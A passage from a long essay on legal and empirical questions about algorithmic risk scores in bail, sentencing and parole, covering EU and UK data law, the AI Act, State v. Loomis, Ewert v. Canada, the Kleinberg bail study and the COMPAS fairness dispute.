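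Europeans also have older rights that don't depend on how officials reached a decision. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the authorities must promptly tell anyone they arrest the reasons for the arrest, and anyone detained can have a court decide quickly whether the detention is lawful. The original trial usually satisfies the right to court review for someone serving a fixed sentence, so that right helps them much less than it helps someone awaiting trial.

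### When a score counts as the decision

An official could avoid both European rules by signing whatever the computer recommends, because the decision would then not be solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that only its customers made decisions.

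The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave her without protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to tell her about the logic because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't tell her because it didn't have that information. The Court of Justice prevented this by holding that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the test is whether the third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes this as the first time the court had interpreted Article 22.

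The judgment concerned the GDPR, but Article 11 of the directive uses the same phrase about decisions based solely on automated processing. If judges read it the same way, a risk score could count as the decision even where a parole panel has the final say. Some members of Louisiana's board refused everyone above low risk while they were still free to depart from the score, so they clearly drew strongly on it. A panel that released half the prisoners with moderate scores probably didn't, but the court set no numerical threshold for the cases in between.

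The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the right to an explanation in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria after the credit agency involved. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, and the agency doesn't necessarily have to disclose its algorithm. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

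That suggestion has the weakness described earlier in Marsh's case, where true advice about drug treatment would not have told him about the clerk's mistake. But he would also be entitled to know which data affected the decision, which should reveal the second revocation.

MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming a trade secret must take the claim to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. So a company can't simply refuse to disclose the information, as SCHUFA did, though a judge may still decide that the customer shouldn't see everything.

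The ruling relies on the GDPR's right to information about the logic involved in automated decisions. The directive for police and prisons also gives people a right of access, but that right does not include this information. European data law therefore gives a customer refused a phone contract a clearer right to an explanation than it gives a prisoner refused parole.

A ruling on airline passenger data may be more useful to the prisoner. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice held that the authorities may not screen passengers for terrorism and serious crime with a self-learning system that changes its own criteria without human review. The Court warned that such a system might be too opaque for anyone to understand why it had flagged a person, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. The Court was interpreting a law about passenger records, but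 the right to an effective remedy is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and covers prisoners too.

### What the AI Act adds

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime are exempt if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime. The preamble's examples of what shouldn't be enough to mark someone as a likely criminal include nationality, number of children and type of car.

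It isn't clear whether the ban would cover a parole score. EU law defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict behaviour, and a score computed from a prisoner's record seems to fit. If the prediction uses nothing else, a prisoner could argue that it is based solely on profiling. A prison service would reply that convictions are verifiable facts and unlike the type of car a prisoner drives. It could also point out that the Act lists tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk, provided they don't rely solely on profiling, so the legislators evidently expected some to be lawful.

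The Act may not cover simple scores. Under its definition, an AI system must infer how to produce its output, so a checklist written by hand doesn't count. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines suggest that the definition also excludes some systems that use logistic regression. Louisiana's tool, TIGER, probably uses that method. This is an odd place to draw the line, because it matters little to a prisoner whether the formula that keeps him in prison counts as AI.

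Article 14 also requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, and disregard or override their output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Regulators enforce these duties on makers and users. A prisoner can complain to a regulator but can't demand a new decision under either article.

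Article 86 of the AI Act gives anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a human decision-maker took part, as long as they were based on a high-risk system's output. Other EU or national laws may restrict this right, and criminal justice authorities would have obvious reasons to seek restrictions.

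In 2026 the EU postponed much of this. Its Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July and moved the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in criminal justice and immigration, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does not affect the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone, which was already in force.

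The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 86, which was due to apply from August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the proposal also postponed the rules that classify them, so a prison service could argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation until December 2027. A separate Commission proposal would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier to justify. It hadn't become law by September 2026, when Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* still listed the original text as in force.

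### State v. Loomis

The United States has no general law like Article 22. The leading case on risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report that included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report warned that scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the score, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under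 supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. First, he said he couldn't check its accuracy because Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on a confidential report. The Wisconsin court thought his case was different because he had seen the same score as the judge, along with 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him. He could correct a wrong answer and offer other evidence that the score was mistaken.

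This would not have protected Loomis against a bad formula. It might not have helped much even against a clerk's mistake, since Loomis, like Glenn Rodríguez in New York, couldn't have shown how much a wrong answer affected his score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court itself had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused it over her objection.

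Loomis also claimed a right to an individual sentence instead of one based on how a group behaves. The court agreed that a sentence determined by COMPAS might violate that right, but it thought a judge who weighs the score along with everything else knows more about the defendant. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

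Loomis's last complaint was that COMPAS took his sex into account, though the lawyers disagreed about how it did so. The court replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both sexes. It also found that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex. He had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the usual basis for challenging sex discrimination, so the court did not decide that question.

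Loomis lost, but the court limited how judges may use these scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

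- the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret;
- the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
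- the corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

The warnings advise judges to be careful with the scores but don't explain how. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 out of 10 as a 7 or a 4, or whether to ignore it.

The ban on determinative scores is also hard to apply. If a judge would give a defendant probation without the score and prison with it, the score has determined the result, however many other factors she considered. But there is no point in having a score that never changes a result. The court presumably meant that a score may change the result but can't be the only support for a sentence. That is a weak limit, because many defendants' records could support either prison or probation, so a judge can usually find other reasons for whichever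 she chooses.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction may achieve little, as the trial judge's explanation shows. He said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but people are poor at knowing what influenced them, and a judge defending his own sentence has a strong motive to believe the score made no difference.

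The court also allowed judges to use low scores to divert people from prison. If a judge diverts 30 of 100 prison-bound people because of their scores, the other 70 go to prison partly because their scores weren't low enough. Someone could defend the distinction by arguing that the 70 deserved prison anyway and the 30 received leniency, but supporters of Louisiana's parole rule could make the same argument.

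The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. The case was about sentencing, though Huq reads it as ruling out fully automated bail decisions. The Wisconsin judges distinguished sentencing from routine corrections decisions, which may carry weaker due process protection, and they listed parole among COMPAS's intended uses. A prisoner challenging an automatic refusal of parole would therefore get limited help from *Loomis*.

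### Why parole gets less protection

American courts protect people about to lose their liberty more strongly than people hoping to regain it. When the Supreme Court upheld federal detention of dangerous defendants before trial in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), it stressed that each defendant got a hearing with a lawyer, that prosecutors had to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, and that the judge had to give written reasons. Someone on parole also has a right to a hearing before the state sends him back to prison.

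By contrast, the Court held in *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979) that a convicted person has no constitutional right to release before the end of a valid sentence. A state that merely offers the possibility of parole owes him no particular procedure. Nebraska's law promised release unless the board found one of several listed reasons against it, and that promise created an interest that due process protects. Even so, the board only had to let the prisoner speak and tell him why he fell short. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), the Court held that federal judges may check whether a prisoner received those two things, but not whether the evidence justified the refusal.

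The Louisiana Supreme Court held in *Bosworth v. Whitley* (1993) that the state's parole law created no protected liberty interest in parole. Without such an interest, judges don't apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, no matter how little a hearing would cost or how many mistakes it would prevent. Calvin Alexander therefore probably had no federal due process right to the parole hearing he was denied.

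The distinction is easier to explain historically than to justify morally. The presumption of innocence is a good reason to require more of the state before it detains a man awaiting trial than before it keeps a convicted prisoner. But both men lose the same amount of liberty if they spend another three years in a cell. If the state has decided to release prisoners who aren't dangerous, one whom it keeps by mistake has a serious complaint, whether or not the statute uses the word "shall" to make release mandatory.

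Alexander might do better under the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, which prevents a state from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995), the Supreme Court considered a new law that let the parole board wait up to three years, instead of one, before reconsidering some prisoners who had killed more than once. The Court upheld it because the board could still hold earlier hearings, and the chance that the delay would keep anyone in prison longer was speculative. *Garner v. Jones* (2000) concerned a Georgia rule that extended the wait for people serving life from three years to eight. The Court asked whether the change created a significant risk of longer imprisonment, which a prisoner can show from the rule itself or from evidence of how the board applies it.

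Louisiana's rule looks harsher than California's or Georgia's because the boards in those states could still release the prisoner, while Louisiana's board can't release anyone whose score is above low. The rule also applies almost entirely to old crimes, since the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who offended after the rule took effect. If the board used to free one in five prisoners with moderate scores, the rule cut their chance of release from 20% to zero.

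The state's best reply is that the sentence hasn't changed. Prisoners in these bands already needed a unanimous vote, few may have got it, and any of them may still qualify if their scores fall. How often the board released people like Alexander is therefore crucial. It released at least one, Alonzo Allen, by a unanimous vote in 2021, but a court would probably want figures. A successful challenge would protect only people whose crimes came before the law, and a state could lawfully adopt the same rule for future crimes.

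### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's leading case is about whether the tools are accurate. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five psychological and risk assessment tools because nobody had shown that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. The prison service used the tools in decisions that affected his security level and prospects of parole, and it had known about the concern since 2000.

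In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert, a Métis prisoner, under a statute that requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The majority held that a score from an assessment tool counts as information, and that recording it correctly isn't enough if the service has ignored good reasons to doubt that the tool works for Indigenous prisoners. Two dissenting judges thought the statute required accurate records but didn't cover the science behind a tool.

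Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had proved only that the prison service never found out whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners, not that they were inaccurate. The Court declared that the service had broken the law but didn't order his release or forbid the tools. Still, it put the burden of research on the service, which had the data and the money, rather than on the prisoner.

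The United Kingdom now allows more automated decisions. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or race. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, which at least discourages officials from approving decisions without reviewing them.

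The Act made a similar change for the police and other criminal justice bodies, which previously needed a law to require or authorise a solely automated decision. They may also withhold the safeguards, including telling the person about the decision, when necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person gets this review without asking, but may not know about it, in which case they can't tell the reviewer what the file has left out.

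### A human, an explanation, a challenge or an accurate tool

The table compares the protections these laws give someone whose liberty depends on a score. It leaves out ordinary appeals and the AI Act's postponed duties.

| Who and where | A human | An explanation | A challenge | An accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in the EU | On request, if a law allows automated decisions at all | Only in the preamble | Can have wrong data corrected | No individual right |
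| Prisoner in the UK | On request, or in a later review | Information about the decision | Yes, with security exceptions | No individual right |
| Defendant at sentencing in Wisconsin | Yes | The judge's other reasons, but not the weights | Can dispute the answers and the score | Warnings to the judge |
| US prisoner whose state law promises parole | A chance to be heard | Why he fell short | Can speak to the board | No |
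| Louisiana prisoner with a moderate score | No | No | No | The statute requires a "validated" tool |
| Federal prisoner in Canada | Not at issue in *Ewert* | Not at issue in *Ewert* | Can sue over an untested tool | Reasonable steps to check it |

Lawmakers promise human involvement more readily than an accurate tool, perhaps because it is easier to provide. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should also give people an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They think this right would fit American legal tradition and that most American proposals rely too heavily on regulating systems in advance. Their case seems strong for detention, since a better tool comes too late for someone already in prison. But a successful challenge requires evidence. Marsh could win his as soon as he saw his file, whereas Ewert could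 see his scores and still needed research that only the prison service could carry out.

None of these rights would have guaranteed Alexander's release. Nobody has reported a mistake in his file, and an explanation couldn't have changed his old parole violations. A Canadian court might have asked whether the tool worked for men of 70. Under Europe's directive he could have asked for a person to intervene, and that person might have noticed that he was nearly blind and in a wheelchair.

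## What it means for a machine to be more reliable than a judge

Louisiana's parole law requires a "validated" risk tool but does not specify what the tool must get right or how often. A machine is more reliable than a judge at some kind of decision if relying on it would lead to fewer or less serious mistakes about the people who face that decision. To apply this test, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake and how serious each kind is. The comparison also has to cover the people the state will use the machine on.

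### What an accuracy figure leaves out

About 15% of the defendants whom New York City judges released before trial between 2008 and 2013 missed a court date. A program that predicted that all of them would turn up would have been about 85% accurate but useless for choosing whom to detain. So the developers' claim that Louisiana's TIGER score is at least 80% accurate means little unless we know what share of prisoners reoffend. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg (2020), in *Risk-Based Sentencing and Predictive Accuracy*, complains that it is often unclear how people infer from a tool's accuracy whether courts may use it.

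A tool can also accurately predict the wrong outcome, such as arrests or returns to prison when legislators want to prevent violence. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a hypothetical city where half the arrests of minority residents are false and none of the arrests of white residents are. A program that doesn't know anyone's race must treat every past arrest as equally strong evidence, while one that does can learn to give minority residents' arrests less weight. But this works only if the outcome it predicts is sound. If the program predicts new arrests and the police keep making false ones, each false arrest will make a wrong prediction look correct.

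An accuracy figure does not show how a tool's errors divide between false detentions and false releases. A tool that wrongly detains 90 people in 1,000 and wrongly releases 10 is as accurate as one that does the reverse.

A score can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about part of the population, as in the earlier example of prisoners who completed drug treatment. Errors about a small group are especially easy to miss. If a score gives 1,000 prisoners a 40% risk and 400 reoffend, it will look calibrated even if only 6 of the 50 prisoners over 65 do. Jeffrey Ewert had a similar worry about Indigenous prisoners in Canada. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that a widely used bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, was miscalibrated by race in Kentucky, sometimes favoring white defendants and sometimes Black defendants.

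A program with fixed weights is more consistent than judges, but it also makes the same mistakes consistently. If it overstates the risk that older men pose, it does so for every older man it assesses in the state.

The simplest way to compare people with machines is to give both the same records and see which predicts better. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people without legal training did about as well as COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The algorithms' lead was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback on their answers. This is closer to the work of judges, who rarely get such feedback quickly, if at all. But judges also see defendants in person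 and hear from lawyers, and an experiment with written records can't show how much that helps.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Records of real decisions would be a better test, but they can't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is an outcome that a program learns from, and the judges' decisions select which defendants have one.

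*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how a program can underestimate risk when it learns only from defendants a judge has released. A judge may see gang tattoos that don't appear in the file. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, and she detains the 30 with tattoos. Of the 70 she releases, 7 miss court. A program that learns from those 70 will give all 100 defendants a risk of 10%, so a state that follows it and frees everyone will expect 10 missed court dates. But if 18 of the 30 with tattoos miss court, the total will be 25.

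When a program would detain someone whom the judge released, we know whether he came to court, and so whether detaining him would have prevented a missed court date. We have to guess what he would have done only when the program would release someone whom the judge detained.

### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

Kleinberg and colleagues based much of their study on released defendants, whose outcomes did not have to be guessed. They had records of 758,027 New York defendants and trained a program on some of those whom judges had released, using age, charges and criminal record but not race. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, so the program predicted missed court dates. They call missed court dates "crime" for convenience, which makes their headline results easy to misread.

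The judges and the program disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released almost half of the 1% the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. The judges might have misjudged these people, or they might have known the risk and thought jail too harsh. One judge's decisions can't show which, because nobody records how risky she thought each defendant was.

The researchers therefore compared judges with each other:

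1. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is on duty. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.
2. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges ranked defendants correctly, the stricter group's extra detainees should have been the riskiest of the rest.
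3. The program could have found all these extra detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third of the people whom the stricter judges added came from there.
4. The researchers then took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and worked out what would have happened if the program had chosen the extra detainees.

The stricter judges detained 6.6 more people in every hundred and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The program would have reduced them by 20.1% if it had detained the same number of extra people. It could also have achieved the 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 more people in every hundred.

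This is strong evidence that judges misjudged risk, but only if the lenient judges weren't unusually good at spotting dangers that aren't in the records. If they were, their screening would make the program look better than it is. The researchers checked this by training a program only on people whom lenient judges released, then using it to predict what happened to people whom stricter judges released. The predictions were about right, but would have been too low if the lenient judges had special insight.

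Judges' inconsistency seems to explain part of the problem. The researchers trained another program to predict judges' decisions, without data on who had missed court. Detaining people in the order the program predicted judges would usually follow achieved the same 9.9% reduction with 4.7 extra detentions per hundred, again fewer than the judges' 6.6. Programs that copied individual judges also did better than the judges themselves. Judges' departures from their usual pattern, perhaps prompted by a defendant's manner or their own mood, made their decisions worse on average.

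### The 42% figure and what it assumes

The study's best-known result comes from a different exercise, which requires guessing. The program ranks every defendant by risk, and the state releases those with the lowest risk. When that frees someone whom a judge detained, the researchers assume he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In the version published in 2018, this reduces detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates, or reduces missed dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people detained. The table gives approximate figures for 1,000 defendants, using rates from the 2017 version.

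| Who decides | Detained | Miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Program, detaining as many | 264 | 85 |
| Program, allowing as many missed dates | 154 | 113 |
| Worst case, detaining as many | 264 | 97 |
| Worst case, allowing as many missed dates | 215 | 113 |

In the worst case, everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court if released. That is very unlikely, and even then about half the gain would remain.

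The simulation also assumes that judges always follow the program. It treats bail as a choice between release and detention, although judges often set a sum of money that some defendants can pay and others can't. Judges may also have aims that the program doesn't account for. Kleinberg and colleagues could check some of these. With the same number of people detained, the program would have cut rearrests for violent crime by 15%, and it could keep the racial make-up of the jail as it was with almost no loss. They couldn't check directly whether judges were sparing people with jobs or families, because the records didn't include those facts.

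Detaining fewer people doesn't make false detention rare. Even in the riskiest 1%, 44% of the people judges released came back to court. Most of the 154 people the program would detain are less risky than that group, so most of them would probably come back if released.

A similar simulation using records from 40 large urban counties showed a smaller gain. The program would have detained 24.5% fewer people with no more missed court dates or rearrests, or reduced missed dates and rearrests by 18.8% while detaining the same number of people. These records didn't identify judges, so the researchers couldn't repeat the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

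Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, later developed a test that gives judges more benefit of the doubt. It finds systematic prediction mistakes only if no consistent aims, together with any private information, could justify a judge's decisions. Suppose half of the people she releases from one group miss court, while at most a fifth of those she detains from another group would have done so. (The upper limit on the second figure comes from the decisions of more lenient judges.) If she cares only about the risk that people will miss court, no view about how bad jail is can justify both choices.

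*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases. At least five of them (20%) made systematic mistakes, treating high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. A statistical rule would have done at least as well as these judges across a range of views about how bad detention is. The other judges may have made mistakes too, since the test detects only decisions that no consistent aims could explain.

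The test still depends on an assumption about which facts matter to judges for their own sake. If a judge releases married defendants because jail would hurt their families, and married defendants happen to miss court more often, her leniency will look like a mistake.

All the New York figures come from cases between 2008 and 2013, and the state changed its bail system substantially in 2019. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained their program on the earlier years and tested it on the first months of 2013, it did at least as well, but a few months is a short test. The two studies also use the same records and share an author, Jens Ludwig, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

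### Why the tools in use have disappointed

Ludwig and Mullainathan think the tools that courts already use have mostly been a disappointment, even though a program can do so well in a simulation. A review of 19 tools found their predictions "moderate at best", and in some places decisions returned to their old pattern within a few years.

Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the people who build and buy the tools more than the technology. Developers often ignore the selective labels problem, or predict one outcome when officials care about several. Agencies give places on social programmes to the people most likely to reoffend, when they should give them to the people the programmes would help most. Louisiana used a score to decide who could leave prison, though it was designed to show who needed classes. Buyers usually can't tell a good tool from a bad one, and no regulator requires trials before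 the tools are used, the way the US Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines.

As evidence that better tools are possible, they cite one that their colleagues helped build for New York in 2019. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, and the new one recommended it for about 84% of each. Some of this increase must come from the cut-off, which the city chose. An outside evaluation would be more persuasive than the builders' own account.

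If states keep buying badly built tools because they can't tell them from good ones, prisoners have less reason than researchers to be encouraged that a good one could be built. That possibility doesn't show that the tool in use is more reliable than the panel it replaces.

### The COMPAS dispute

A tool can also be equally reliable for two groups by one measure and unequally reliable by another. In 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with records of new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white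 defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017 how the measures are connected:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as risky who do reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
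- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. Half of one group reoffend, and 30% of the other do. In each group, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the tool misses 30% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3).

| Base rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | People who don't reoffend | False positive rate |
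|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 350 | 233 | 500 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 210 | 140 | 700 | 20% |

In the first group, the tool flags 70% of the 500 reoffenders, which is 350 people. They have to make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool must also flag about 233 people who won't reoffend. The second group has fewer reoffenders, so the tool flags fewer people by mistake. It also has more people who won't reoffend, so a smaller share of them are wrongly flagged.

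When base rates differ, a tool with the same PPV in both groups can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both, unless its predictions are perfect. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 20% while keeping its PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to flag only 150 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 350. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that this kind of conflict also affects human predictions, so replacing COMPAS with a parole board wouldn't remove it.

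Different base rates explain only part of the gap in Broward County. The Black defendants' false positive rate would have been about 27% if their base rate had been 39%, like the white defendants', instead of 51%, and nothing else in the formula had changed. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the false negative rates. COMPAS gave low scores to 48% of the white defendants who reoffended and to 28% of the Black defendants who did.

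Unequal false positive rates don't prove that a tool treats anyone unjustly. Two people with the same record can get the same score and face the same cut-off even if their groups have very different rates. A single cut-off also weighs false detention against false release in the same way for everyone, which Dworkin's right to consistency seems to require. And the rate can fall without anyone being better off. If the police arrested another 500 harmless people from the first group and the tool gave them all low scores, the group's false positive rate would drop from 47% to 23%, but the same 233 people would still be wrongly flagged.

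But equal predictive values don't prove that a tool is fair either. Northpointe's defence used new charges to measure reoffending. If 70 of the 350 people counted as rightly flagged in the first group had been charged with things they didn't do, the true PPV would be 48% instead of 60%. This is harder to check when courts use a score for bail, because detained people have no outcomes to count (the selective labels problem). Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, developed ways to measure discrimination despite this problem.

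The false positive rate shows which group's harmless members are wrongly flagged more often. In the example, a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. If poverty or past discrimination raised the first group's base rate, its harmless members suffer for an injustice the tool didn't create. Jorgensen would count that as an unfair burden, whether the tool was accurate or biased.

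### Whether anyone can measure a good sentence

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law makes bail decisions depend on a prediction. They warned that it would be foolish to claim that a program improves sentencing just because it predicts reoffending well, since sentences also reflect retribution, deterrence and remorse. Also, no later event can show whether a sentence was right.

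Ryberg (2024) asks in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* how anyone could tell which of two sentencing algorithms performs better. He sets aside bias, secrecy and cost, and assumes that both give sentences that look sensible.

An algorithm whose sentences are closer to those of human judges isn't necessarily more reliable, because the judges may be biased. If a biased judge gives someone eight months when an unbiased sentence would be six, an algorithm that recommends six is better but scores worse when compared with the judge. The JusticeAxis researchers used a similar measure when they treated the court's decision as the right answer. Doctors don't want a program for reading scans to repeat radiologists' mistakes, and Ryberg sees no reason to expect less of one used in court.

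Another answer is to prefer the algorithm whose sentences better fit the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg accepts this in principle but thinks it is almost useless in practice. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and even the leading theories don't specify exact sentences. A retributivist can say that robbery deserves more punishment than theft, but not how many months either deserves. A utilitarian would need to know whether a seventh month in prison does more good than harm, and the evidence is rarely that precise.

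Many theorists do agree that courts punish too harshly. Andreas von Hirsch, for example, argued that even the most serious crimes should seldom bring more than five years in prison. One might therefore prefer the more lenient algorithm, at least until sentences are no longer too long. This also counts against training a program on past sentences, because it would learn to repeat the excess. But the rule helps only when one algorithm is clearly more lenient. In Ryberg's example, three offenders all get more than they deserve:

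| Offender | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 4 months |
| B | 6 months | 3 months |
| C | 8 months | 9 months |

The first algorithm imposes 17 months in total and the second imposes 16, but two of the three offenders are better off under the first. Ryberg knows of no retributivist theory that explains how to compare the two algorithms. He also expects real choices to look like this, since few governments would buy an algorithm that departed sharply from current sentences.

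The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao thinks we should compare sentencing algorithms with the judges we have, not with an ideal that no court has reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book as Chiao's, answers that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement unless we know what ideal it is supposed to bring us closer to.

That reply is right about close cases, but some failures are obvious without a complete theory. A court shouldn't give a burglar a longer sentence because of his race or a football result, or punish a minor theft more harshly than a violent robbery. If an algorithm avoids such mistakes more often than judges do, that is a real advantage. But it doesn't settle how long sentences should be, because two algorithms could pass all these checks while one gave burglars a year in prison and the other three.

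## Human review of a machine's recommendation

In most courts that use risk scores, the program makes a recommendation and a judge decides. When Polk County, Iowa, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for bail hearings, the chief judge of its district promised in an Iowa Judicial Branch press release that judges would "continue to exercise independent judgment". Louisiana's parole board worked in much the same way until 2024.

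Supporters of human review expect it to reduce mistakes, catch unusual cases that the program can't recognise, and leave someone accountable for the result. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists accountability among the reasons people still make many important decisions despite their known weaknesses.

Review reduces mistakes only if the reviewer overrules the program in the right cases. Suppose a program gets 700 of 1,000 bail decisions right, and a judge overrules it in 100 of them. If she chose those 100 at random, about 30 of her changes would correct a mistake and 70 would create one, raising the total from 300 mistakes to about 340. If all mistakes are equally bad, more than half of her changes must be corrections for her review to do any good.

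### Kentucky and Virginia

In June 2011 Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions and recommended that judges not set money bail for lower-risk defendants. The economist Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

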